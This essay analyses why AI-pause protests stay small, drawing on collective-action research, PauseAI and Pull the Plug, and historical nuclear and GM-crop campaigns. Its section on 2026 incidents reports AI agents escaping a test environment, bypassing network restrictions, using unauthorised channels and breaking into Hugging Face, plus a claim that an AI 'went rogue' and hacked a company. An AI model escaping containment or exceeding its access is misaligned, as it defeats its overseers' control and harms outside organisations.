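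Local opposition can also lose its influence when the power to refuse a project moves to another body. After objections in Ireland helped to drive Apple away from a planned data centre in 2018, the government changed the law so that large applications bypassed local councils. In 2021 the grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin because it feared blackouts. Parliament never passed the moratorium that campaigners wanted, and the operator's restriction lapsed in December 2025. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, up from 5% a decade earlier.

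### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with AI's effects on jobs and children. They think this could also help address catastrophic risks. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then apply the same measures to more dangerous systems. They compare this approach with environmental policy, which brought together concerns as different as air quality and biodiversity.

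The entrepreneur makes a similar case from Britain's Online Safety Act. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, her father campaigned against the way the platform promoted it. The Act that eventually followed gave platforms duties well beyond the original complaint. This is good evidence that one family's tragedy can lead to a broad law, but weaker evidence that one could lead to a pause, because the Act still regulates the kind of product that caused the harm. A law that makes chatbots safer for children would not obviously lead to limits on training.

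Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their strategy might achieve nothing beyond parental controls or content warnings. The data centre disputes have the same weakness. In Uruguay, campaigners went to court in 2022 and learned that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google eventually shrank the project and dropped the plan to cool it with water. This was a success for people worried about drought, but the project still went ahead, which did not help those worried about losing control of AI. Even blocking a data centre altogether may simply move it to another town.

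If enough places refused data centres, the effect on frontier AI could be greater, since companies need somewhere to put their computers. Sanders has called for a national moratorium on building data centres. 404 Media's *People Hate Datacenters, Survey Finds* quotes him arguing that AI should work for everyone and "not just a handful of billionaires". Companies would find a national moratorium much harder to avoid than one council's refusal, but they could still build abroad and train models in their existing centres.

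Campaigners who lead with extinction can also point out that it is their actual reason for protesting. A group that talked about water while mainly fearing extinction would mislead its recruits, and would probably lose them once the water problem was solved. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argues that a mass movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, and make fairly sweeping claims to do so. He advises people who worry about AI safety not to build one. Trippenbach and colleagues also oppose a movement devoted only to catastrophic risk, but want a broader one.

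A message that does badly on average may still be the best one for recruiting activists. In a hypothetical city of one million adults, a message about electricity bills might persuade 100,000 people to sign a petition but nobody to march, while a message about extinction might persuade 1,000 people to march and leave everyone else unmoved. The extinction message would score terribly in a survey, where the other would do well, but it would produce the largest AI protest ever held. Most of the marchers in San Francisco in March 2026 apparently thought that AI was quite likely to kill everyone. None of the three message studies was designed to find such a small and committed group.

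Campaigners may also be able to tell better stories about the future. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study that compared several stories about AI harms. The most compelling was about a single victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. A harm evidently doesn't need to have happened to hold people's attention, though an attack with one victim is very different from human extinction.

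Some groups are changing who delivers the message rather than what it says. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to warn their followers about rogue AI. *Messages, frames and messengers* proposes an AI equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British organisation that tests messages and trains people whom the public already trusts to deliver them. An argument about extinction might be more effective coming from a familiar person than as a paragraph in an online survey.

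Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that campaigners do not have to choose between present harms and less likely but very serious ones. Hoes and Gilardi's results support her view, at least on public concern. But a broad message does not guarantee a large turnout. Unions and climate groups backed Irreplaceable's Tuesday walkout, yet it drew only about two dozen people in San Francisco.

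## Why people who agree stay at home

A message can convince someone that AI companies should stop without convincing her to give up a Saturday to march. She may reason that the march will go ahead without her, and that a pause would protect her whether or not she helped to win it. The economist Mancur Olson analysed this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Economists call the result the free-rider problem, in which people have reason to leave the work of winning a shared good to others because they would benefit from it anyway.

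### One more marcher

Olson's argument starts with a good that nobody can be shut out of. If governments agreed to a pause, people who had marched for it would be no safer than people who had spent the day in bed. A self-interested person therefore considers only what her own attendance would change. She goes if

*p × B + R > C*

Here *p* is the amount by which her presence raises the chance of success, and *B* is how much she values success. *R* is any personal reward from going, such as seeing friends or feeling that she has done her part. *C* covers the time, fares and possible embarrassment of going.

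If a march of 300 people has one chance in 10,000 of bringing about a pause, and everyone contributes equally, each marcher adds one chance in three million. If a pause would be worth £30,000 to her, her contribution is worth a penny. If the afternoon and the train fare cost her £40, *R* has to cover almost all of that for the march to be worth attending. Someone who expects to enjoy the day with friends may get £40 worth of pleasure from it, but someone going alone probably won't.

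The numbers are invented, but they suggest that organisers might raise turnout more by offering something to those who come than by strengthening support for a pause. Persuading her to want a pause twice as much would add another penny to her expected benefit from attending, while the free lunch that the London organisers promised in February 2026 was worth several hundred times that.

Olson thought that large groups would find it hardest to organise, because each member's share of the benefit is small and nobody notices one absence. AI developers don't have this problem. There are only a few of them, and each could gain or lose billions from a new law, so each has reason to pay for lobbyists even if its rivals do not. PauseAI UK hopes to lobby in a similar way, and imagines a future in which 10,000 dedicated volunteers press MPs as relentlessly as the American sugar industry presses Congress.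 But those volunteers would have less personal incentive than people in the sugar industry, who were defending their own jobs, because the benefits of their work would go to everybody.

Olson's argument, taken literally, implies that hardly anyone will march about anything, yet 550,000 people marched in The Hague in 1983. Its defenders can reply that the personal rewards must have been high that day, but unless someone measures those rewards, the same reply can explain a crowd of any size. The formula is more useful for working out what might change a person's mind about marching than for predicting turnout.

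### When the stake is extinction

Even if a pause could prevent extinction, a person who considers only her own survival has too little reason to spend an afternoon marching. If a pause would cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points, and her attendance raises the chance of a pause by one in three million, she has a one in 60 million chance of preventing extinction. If she values her own life at £2 million, roughly the figure the British government uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, her contribution is worth about 3p to her.

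The answer is very different if she cares about other people. A one in 60 million chance of saving eight billion lives saves more than 130 lives on average. Even if she gave each stranger a thousandth of the weight she gives herself, her contribution would be worth over £250,000 to her. Free-riding can explain why selfish people stay at home, but an altruist who believed these numbers should march.

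Few people think this way in practice. In Coleman and colleagues' experiments, training in expected value did not change participants' priorities. The one chance in 10,000 is also a guess. If a march made the cause look ridiculous, *p* would be negative, and a larger stake would be a stronger reason to stay away.

Some people who worry about AI do make calculations of this kind and can still decide not to march. A huge stake raises the value of everything that might reduce the risk, including research, donations and a career in government. Anyone who thinks an afternoon of safety research is more likely to prevent extinction than an afternoon of marching will do the research.

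### How one person can hold back a crowd

In Olson's account, each marcher decides alone, but many people first want to know who else is going. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must already be taking part before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In his main example, a riot, "instigators" have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while cautious people may wait until 80% or 90% of the group has joined.

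He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and the two of them are enough for the person with a threshold of 2. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would break a window and nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two people rioting first. The average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of rioters would fall from 100 to 1. A reporter would probably describe the first group as a mob and the second as law-abiding citizens watching a vandal, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both groups.

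Small differences in thresholds may matter less in real crowds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour reduces the effect of these differences on the outcome. In the second square, one of the people waiting for two others might join early on a whim, and the riot would then spread as before.

If people's willingness to join an AI protest depends on how many others are there, a turnout of 300 is weak evidence of how many would march under slightly different conditions. The next most willing people in the city might join only once 400 others were there. An organiser who brought in 100 extra people by coach would then set off further growth. But if the next group was waiting for 5,000, the extra 100 would attract nobody else. An organiser couldn't tell which was the case from the original turnout without trying it.

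People usually decide whether to march before they can see the crowd, so they guess its size from sign-up pages, news coverage and what their friends say. Organisers can help by letting people promise to come only if enough others do. The supporter who urged employees of AI companies to join the July 2026 march in San Francisco suggested that they make this kind of agreement with coworkers. He argued that if ten went, the story would be that employees had attended, and no single person would stand out.

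### The Hong Kong experiment

Olson's free-rider argument implies that people who hear a protest will be large are more likely to stay home, because they expect others to do the work. Granovetter's threshold model implies the opposite, because people who are wavering join once they see that enough others are going.

Cantoni, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), a study of students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Hong Kong's democrats marched every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. A week before the 2016 march, the researchers asked students whether they planned to go and what percentage of the other students in the study they thought planned to, with a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% planned to go or thought it more likely than not. The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly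 chosen two-thirds of the students the true figure. Two weeks later, they asked all the students whether they had gone.

Of the 1,234 students who completed all three surveys, only 3% had attended. The table shows how attendance differed between students who heard the true figure and those who did not.

| Earlier guess about others' plans | Attended without hearing the figure | Attended after hearing it |
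|---|---|---|
| Too low (873 students) | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Too high (361 students) | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students became less likely to march after learning that more of their classmates planned to go than they had thought, and more likely after learning that fewer planned to. Both results fit free-riding and contradict a model in which larger crowds always attract more people.

These differences depend on very few students. Among those who had guessed too low, 10 of the 288 who were not told the figure attended, compared with 8 of the 585 who were told. That difference was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. Among those who had guessed too high, 1 of the 113 who were not told the figure attended, compared with 18 of the 248 who were told. That difference is much less likely to be due to chance, though it still depends on 19 people.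 Students reported their own attendance, but separate tests suggested that they were willing to answer honestly about sensitive political views.

Cantoni and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Students may have left it to others to make the crowd big enough. They also thought a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a crackdown, and fear of a crackdown may have mattered more. Finally, some may have wanted to show how committed they were, which is easier at a small march. The researchers found some evidence for each.

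The experiment is compatible with the idea of thresholds, but it means that people may have an upper limit on turnout as well as a lower one. Someone might want at least 50 companions to avoid feeling foolish, yet stay at home if 50,000 are going. Cantoni and colleagues warn that the effect might reverse at a different level of turnout, even at the same march. They expect free-riding mostly in long-running movements and in places where the government tolerates some protest.

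AI marches take place in countries that tolerate protest, but they are much smaller than the Hong Kong marches. About half a million people marched in Hong Kong in 2003 and the government withdrew a security bill, so a student there in 2016 could plausibly believe that enough other people would turn out. Nobody could believe that about an AI march of 300 people, so supporters are more likely to stay away because the crowd is too small than because it is large enough without them. If AI marches grew to tens of thousands of people, telling supporters that each march was bigger than the last might start to keep some of them at home.

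### Misjudging other people's views

People react to how big they think a movement is, and they are often wrong. In the Hong Kong experiment, 71% of the students underestimated how many others planned to march. The average guess was still close to the truth because a minority guessed far too high.

People can underestimate how many others share their opinions. In 2022 the psychologists Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber reported that between 66% and 80% of Americans supported several major climate policies, but that Americans on average guessed only 37% to 43%. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. They then keep quiet, and others take their silence as disagreement.

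PauseAI's leaders hope that each person who speaks up about AI will make it easier for the next, until much private worry becomes public. This is most plausible for worry about extinction, which people may fear looking silly for raising. It is less plausible for worry about AI in general, because news reports regularly mention how many people share it.

The Hong Kong results suggest being careful about how to correct such mistakes. Telling people that most of their neighbours agree with them could make marching less embarrassing. That message is easy to confuse with telling them that thousands of neighbours are going, which could give them an excuse to stay at home because it implies that somebody else will do the work.

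### Being asked by a friend

Among people who already agree with a cause, personal contact seems to affect attendance more than conviction does. In the Freedom Summer campaign of 1964, civil rights groups recruited mostly white students from the northern United States to register black voters in Mississippi. Three of the campaigners were murdered near its start. The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 239 who had been accepted but withdrew. Both groups strongly supported the cause, but those who went belonged to more organisations, had more experience of activism and had closer ties to other volunteers.

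Freedom Summer required far more of people than a march through London, but studies of ordinary protests have found similar results. Alan Schussman and Sarah Soule analysed a 1990 national survey of Americans and reported in 2005 that being asked to protest was the strongest predictor of doing so. Selection may explain part of this, since people tend to invite those who are likely to say yes.

Experiments on voting avoid that problem because researchers choose at random whom to contact. According to Cantoni and colleagues, visits at the door by strangers in one American study led about 16% of people to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home, while leaflets in the post led only 1% to do so. Even a short conversation with a stranger can therefore achieve much more than a leaflet.

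An invitation from a friend tells the person about the march, which is the second of Klandermans and Oegema's four steps. It also raises the personal reward, because they will spend time with a friend, and assures them that at least one other person will be there. Refusing a friend is also a little more awkward than ignoring a poster.

Friends may also keep people coming back to protests. In another Hong Kong experiment, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues gave randomly chosen university students an indirect incentive to attend one protest (*Persistent Political Engagement*, 2019). Those students were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. In the version published in 2021, this happened only when enough of a student's classmates had also received the incentive. Protesting apparently became a habit only for students who had gone with people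 they knew.

Almost everyone at the March 2026 protest in San Francisco came because they knew someone else who was going. A group that recruits through friends will soon run out of new people to invite if its members all have the same friends.

### Groups with little money and few members

Organisations can overcome that limit by sending people into unfamiliar neighbourhoods, workplaces and colleges, but this takes staff or many volunteers, and the AI groups have few of either. The table uses the groups' own figures from 2026, except for PauseAI US's, which comes from someone who attended its Washington conference.

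| Group | Money | Size |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (global organisation) | Under $600,000 in total since 2023 | More than 15 national groups; about 200 people a month apply to volunteer |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 a year | A small team and new local groups |
| PauseAI France | Pays its own staff | More than 100 paying members; ten new local groups since December 2025 |
| PauseAI US | Not given | About 30 local groups, with a goal of about 75 |

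PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, with its own leaders. PauseAI admits that the similar names confuse people, and potential supporters have pressed it to explain how the two are related.

In mid-2026 PauseAI said its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences, and about $1 million to hire regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser. With $3.5 million it would also pay for advertising and larger conferences. PauseAI UK had funding only until the end of June. When PauseAI UK last gave a figure, its appeal to cover a £100,000 budget had raised about £5,000 from individuals.

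The free-rider problem also affects donations, because a pause would protect people who gave nothing. A union can overcome this by offering its members legal help or better pay, whereas PauseAI mostly offers friendship, training and a sense of purpose.

PauseAI's leaders say that newcomers are arriving faster than the group can take them in. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let the group build a large and effective movement within two years. If they are right, money for organisers could raise turnout considerably. But 200 applications a month across 15 countries averages about 13 per country, and filling in a form is much easier than turning up to a protest. PauseAI could easily test its claim by reporting how many applicants are still active six months later.

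The movement's budget limits what it can do, although marches can be cheap. Groups with very little money organized the London protest that drew 300 people.

### Why AI safety supporters avoid protests

People who already believe that AI could kill everyone would seem to be the most promising recruits for protests. Many belong to the AI safety community, the researchers and policy workers who try to prevent AI disasters. This community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Both communities have been slow to join street protests. Members have offered several explanations in online discussions, though these discussions are not a representative sample.

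Some people dislike the style of protests. One person who went to PauseAI UK demonstrations had expected angry crowds and simplistic slogans, and worried about seeming like "the kind of person that goes to protests". Others see protest as a left-wing activity that they don't know how to do. One recalled a protest outside OpenAI in 2024 where the most talented speaker talked about Palestine, with a passion nobody else there could match.

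Another group doubts that mass movements handle technical questions well. One critic pointed out that environmentalists had harmed their own cause by opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and argued that sober experts had achieved more on nuclear strategy. People who hold this view would rather have colleagues inside governments and AI companies. Some also fear that being photographed at a march could damage their careers, particularly if they work for an AI company.

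Some people who share the protesters' concerns about AI disagree with the demand for a pause. Many people with these concerns also expect AI to cure diseases and make people richer if it does not kill them. One person who joined a protest against Meta said he would accept a pause only if the chance of doom was greater than one in three. Others worry that a pause would restrict companies while independent researchers carried on at home.

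Organisers can do something about the first of these problems. The person who had expected angry crowds met thoughtful people, had detailed conversations with passers-by and was glad to have gone. But a friendlier march will not attract somebody who thinks a pause is a mistake or who sincerely believes research is a better use of the day.

In reply to critics of mass movements, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, accepts that a protest movement carries risks but thinks letting AI companies carry on is riskier. He cites the campaigns against slavery and for women's votes and civil rights as evidence that popular movements can be right. He argues that marchers don't need to understand the technical problem in detail, because it is a simple idea that creating something smarter than yourself is dangerous. He also thinks PauseAI's demand is hard to distort because it is in the group's name.

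His examples are weaker than they look, because those campaigns demanded rights that most people could understand, while a pause would require rules about chips and computing power. But marchers don't have to write those rules. PauseAI generally leaves treaty drafting to policy organisations and tries to create the pressure that would get a treaty signed. At its Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

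### An uneasy alliance

If only effective altruists joined the movement, its protests would be very small, as one of its critics has warned. To grow, the movement has to work with people who object to what AI is doing now. The London march of February 2026 was the most ambitious attempt at this so far, and the two groups remember it differently.

PauseAI UK says that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the march. A participant who looked at the sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug brought three people for every one from PauseAI. Another estimated that half the placards carried PauseAI's messages and a third Pull the Plug's. None of these is a proper count, but if the sign-ups are the best guide, only about 75 of the 300 marchers came through PauseAI.

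The participant who judged the placards expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise welcomes AI. He liked walking with others who wanted to prevent that, but thought most speeches expressed a generic hostility to big technology companies. He refused to join several chants, including a call for "techbros" to get "back in the basement". He said he might go to another PauseAI protest, though probably not one held jointly with a group he disliked. The "techbros" chant also set off a long argument among PauseAI UK's members, which the chant's opponents apparently won.

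PauseAI's leaders are more hopeful about the discussion in the church afterwards, where they say people who had come because of present harms arrived at the idea of a pause on their own. But the participant remembered the final summary as a long list of concerns, with extinction first. One table had agreed mainly that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Both accounts could be true of different tables, and neither shows how many people changed their minds.

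A full-time PauseAI volunteer defended the alliance, arguing that more people had come and the message had lost little. He reasoned that people who fear losing power to AI companies are already partway to fearing that everyone will lose power to AI. PauseAI has since used a similar approach in a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe. In France, the campaign brought in six partner organisations and led to demonstrations in three cities.

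PauseAI also wants to keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling, which it fears could make the group look hostile to technology or link it to violence. National groups must accept a common charter, and the global organisation can withdraw their right to use its name. This should protect the group's message, but it is hard to do while recruiting from the much larger number of people who simply dislike AI, who may well have made up most of PauseAI's biggest crowd.

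### How the organisers hope to grow

PauseAI's main plan is to train organisers who then train others, so that growth depends less on paid staff and more on invitations from people recruits already trust. About 80 people from 15 countries attended its conference in Brussels, and some of them founded a Belgian group within weeks. PauseAI UK holds conferences alongside its protests because people sign up for a talk more readily than for a march, and it can then invite them to both. This fits the research on recruitment, since somebody who has just spent a day with other members will know people at the march.

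The groups also offer easier ways to take part than protesting. PauseAI built a tool that helps supporters send a personalised email to a politician in under a minute. Its first campaign with the tool produced thousands of emails in 14 countries. Some of those supporters may later march, but others may feel they have already done enough.

PauseAI UK believes that people will be persuaded mainly by progress in AI. Its leaders picture the amount of evidence people need before becoming concerned as a bell curve, with more people reaching that point as AI improves. The group says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and in one of its scenarios a million people eventually march through Westminster.

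At that rate, marches would grow from 300 people in February 2026 to a million only at the end of 2032, even if growth never slowed. PauseAI UK's scenario for reaching a million depends on a serious but survivable AI disaster rather than steady growth. The disaster makes millions of people aware of the danger, and volunteers who have already built the network send them the sign-up page.

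## Whether accidents bring out crowds

The disaster in PauseAI UK's scenario would be a trigger event, a sudden, widely reported event that makes a risk visible and may bring people onto the streets. Many organisers justify small protests as preparation for a trigger event, because they expect an existing group to grow quickly after one.

In an online debate about PauseAI's strategy, one critic, who also worries about AI, argued that a protest movement that has not grown much for many months is unlikely to start growing, so there is little point in founding it early. He had joined campaigns against an American copyright bill and a new railway station in Stuttgart, and remembered both as beginning with large protests. Others replied that the Stuttgart campaigners could draw on a long history of environmental protest in the region. An organiser admitted that her protests in San Francisco had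 stayed at 25 to 40 people, but said the group was now active in more places.

Both sides could be right. Most groups that stop growing may stay small for good, while the few that survive could still matter a great deal after a shock. A trigger is also easy to identify afterwards, because something alarming has usually happened shortly before any large march. A fair test has to include accidents that drew almost no protest and large marches that followed no accident.

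### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

American opponents of nuclear power were already well organised when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. In New Hampshire, the Clamshell Alliance had been fighting a planned plant at Seabrook since 1976. Police arrested 18 people when the group first occupied the site that August, and more than 1,400 at another occupation in spring 1977. In June 1978, as many as 20,000 people attended a legal rally there.

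Thirty-nine days after the Three Mile Island accident, about 65,000 people marched in Washington. In September nearly 200,000 came to a rally in New York, though some probably came to hear the famous musicians who were performing. The accident almost certainly helped, since no American protest against nuclear power had been nearly as large before. But the movement had already grown in under two years from a few people climbing over a fence to a rally of thousands. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that a shock can speed up a growing movement, but much weaker evidence that it can revive a stagnant one.

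An earlier accident did not lead to mass protest. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire that disabled many of the safety systems. The Clamshell Alliance did not yet exist. The fire was also out within hours, whereas the crisis at Three Mile Island lasted for days and led the news throughout.

On 25 March 1979, West German farmers set out with their tractors from Gorleben, where the government wanted to build a nuclear waste plant, to protest in Hanover, the state capital. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted down while they were on the road, and about 100,000 people met them in Hanover on 31 March. Nobody knows how many came because of the accident, but the organisers had already given those who did a time and place to protest.

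Much the same happened in Germany in 2011. On 12 March, the day after an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between a reactor and Stuttgart, a protest planned long before the disaster. Two weeks later, organisers counted about 250,000 people at marches in four German cities. Most other countries saw nothing comparable, although their citizens had watched the same pictures. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and it was near a peak when the disaster happened because the country had spent the previous year arguing over whether to keep its reactors open for longer.

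Japan's own protests are harder to reconcile with the critic's view. In March 2012, a year after the disaster, about 300 people began gathering on Fridays outside the prime minister's office in Tokyo, roughly as many as marched against AI in London in February 2026. By the end of June, police put the crowd at about 20,000, while organisers put it at up to 200,000. The government had decided to restart two reactors, which gave people a specific decision to oppose. A small protest can evidently grow fast long after an accident, though this one had been small for only a few months.

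### A million people and no accident

On 12 June 1982, one of the largest political demonstrations in American history took place in the streets around Central Park in New York. Estimates of the crowd ranged from well over half a million to a million people, and their main demand was nuclear disarmament. They were not responding to a nuclear explosion or a reactor accident.

The occasion was a United Nations special session on disarmament. An earlier session, in 1978, had drawn only 15,000 to 20,000 protesters to New York, so the meeting cannot explain the crowd. Since then, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, President Reagan had begun a large military build-up, and members of his administration had talked about surviving a nuclear war. Campaigners had also found a simple demand, that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. More than a hundred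 town meetings in Vermont endorsed it in March 1982. Churches, unions and peace groups could then invite their own members to New York.

Under the proposed freeze, as under the conditional pause, neither side would have to stop alone. The freeze campaign differed in addressing two governments, which already had treaties on nuclear weapons and some means of checking on each other.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people respond to how they interpret a technology as well as to what it does, just as customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Society could therefore change abruptly, in what he calls a "social singularity", because people expect very powerful AI, even if it never arrives. The theory allows for mass protest without an accident, but it does not predict when people will march. His historical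 analogies illustrate the proposed mechanisms but do not test whether they are real.

The idea of a trigger event helps predict turnout only if it excludes policy changes over several years, such as Reagan's build-up. Otherwise, almost any march would have a trigger. On this narrower definition, the 1982 march shows that a protest can draw a large crowd without an accident when people already fear a danger, politicians seem to be making it worse and large organisations are ready to act.

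### How Europe turned against genetically modified crops

European campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won a halt to new approvals without a clear accident or a very large march. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered, usually to resist weedkiller or insects. Green parties and environmental groups had questioned their safety since the 1980s, but most of the public knew little about the technology and few politicians were interested. In February 1996, two British supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes, clearly labelled and at a lower price, and it sold well.

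Opposition then rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The groups that benefited had been campaigning for about a decade with little success, which is evidence against the claim that movements seldom recover from a slow start.

The nearest thing to a trigger event was a disaster in another industry. In March 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, "mad cow disease"). Ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe. Later that year, ships brought the first large cargoes of American GM soya to Europe, and officials said that was safe too.

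BSE gave people a reason to doubt the officials who approved new foods, although it had nothing to do with genetic modification. The social psychologist George Gaskell and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 1999 that Americans trusted their food regulators more than Europeans trusted theirs. BSE cannot be the whole explanation, because opposition was higher in Greece than in Britain, and Greece did not record a case until 2001.

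The United States later had something closer to a GM accident. In September 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products. The scandal led to neither mass protests nor a national halt, perhaps because Americans still trusted their regulators and investigators found no proof that StarLink had made anyone ill.

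In Europe, supermarkets gave the campaigners much of their power. The sociologist Rachel Schurman argued in 2004 that food retailers were vulnerable because they competed for the same shoppers and had brands to protect. The British chain Iceland promised in March 1998 to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food, and by spring 1999 its main rivals had done the same. They gave up little by doing so, because GM soya offered shoppers no noticeable benefit. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the European Union (EU) tightened its rules. The EU approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004.

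AI campaigners have no obvious equivalent of the supermarkets. Many people use chatbots every day and would notice if they disappeared, and AI developers' investors will accept years of losses in the hope of much larger profits. A few European governments could also hold up GM approvals for the whole EU, whereas a lasting pause on frontier AI would probably need both the United States and China to agree. The GM campaign is therefore an encouraging precedent for small groups that want to change public opinion, but a weaker one for those that want to stop AI companies. It also suggests that AI campaigners might benefit from a scandal about another technology, if it destroyed trust in the companies or officials who vouch for AI.

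### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents had bypassed network restrictions and communicated through unauthorised channels, Yeni Şafak reported. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. By the time of the September march in San Francisco, the company had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, Africanews reported. That month, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Later in September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported.

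Many people responded, but most did not march. The break-in prompted AI company employees to start the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to the Russian-language technology site InfoCity and Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). In August the campaign group WeMove Europe cited the incidents when it asked people to sign a petition for a temporary pause. Its *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) began by claiming that Meta's AI had hacked a real company, and described this as the third time in a few weeks that an AI system had "gone rogue".

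PauseAI's recruitment rose too. Weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action, joined Pull the Plug after both events and soon helped disrupt a technology industry dinner in London. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said that handing out flyers at a Brixton station had never been easier.

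Attendance at marches did not rise similarly. The fairest comparison is between Stop the AI Race's two Saturday marches in San Francisco. Between 200 and 400 people came on 11 July, five days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. About 150 came on 14 November, according to an AFP report in La Nación, *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. In London, PauseAI UK attracted "hundreds" in November, compared with about 300 in February. The weekday protests in between were much smaller.

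But the campaign may have spread out more than it shrank. The November march in San Francisco was one of about 20 around the world that day, and an organiser counted about 100 people at the one in Paris. If the other 18 or so had averaged 25 people, the worldwide total would have been about 700, well above the highest estimate for San Francisco in July. Most of those cities have no count, so the true total could be much lower or higher.

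Katia Bravo, a Berkeley student who joined the San Francisco march, was not discouraged by its size. In enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*, she said that people might hear the movement as a whisper, but that there would be silence if the protesters stopped and a lot of noise if they all kept whispering together. Organisers make the same argument for keeping small groups going, and the autumn's recruitment figures support it better than the autumn's turnouts do.

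### Why turnout barely changed

The AI incidents and the nuclear accidents were both widely reported, but the nuclear accidents drew far larger crowds. The table compares four shocks and what followed each.

| Shock | Organised opposition beforehand | Large protest afterwards | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry fire, 1975 | Scattered local groups | None | |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Growing alliances that had held a rally of up to 20,000 | About 65,000 in Washington | 39 days |
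| Fukushima, 2011 (response in Germany) | A national movement near its peak | About 250,000 in four cities, by the organisers' count | 15 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | A few groups, whose largest marches had drawn 200 to 400 | About 150 in San Francisco; "hundreds" in London | About four months |

People may need to see victims before they protest, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. Three Mile Island is a problem for this explanation, because most health studies found no clear evidence that the accident had injured anyone either. But after the governor advised pregnant women and young children near the plant to leave, about 140,000 people left the area. Television viewers could see frightened families and the plant's cooling towers. The break-in forced nobody to leave home, and there was very little to film.

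The incident was also hard to understand. To see why it was alarming, people had to know what AI agents were, why OpenAI had isolated them and what it meant for them to get out. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and did not need this explained, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that it was the first safety incident he had felt viscerally, and that he was a little surprised many others had not reacted the same way.

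Coxon's resignation caused no injuries or damage, but it coincided with almost seven times as many weekly sign-ups as the break-in. Quitting a job because AI could kill everyone is much easier to understand than a failure of network security. The comparison is imperfect because PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and people had by then heard two months of alarming news. If people respond mainly to victims, an AI failure that injured hospital patients should bring out many more of them than a technical breach with similar coverage, but another resignation might draw nearly as many if it matters more that the event is easy to understand.

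Neither event made AI a leading political issue. The pollster David Shor reported that its importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, yet it still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, expects a much stronger political reaction once that ranking rises. Shor's figures suggest that a shock can greatly increase concern about AI and still leave it well below the issues that usually draw large protests. In the same polling, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so disbelief was not the main obstacle.

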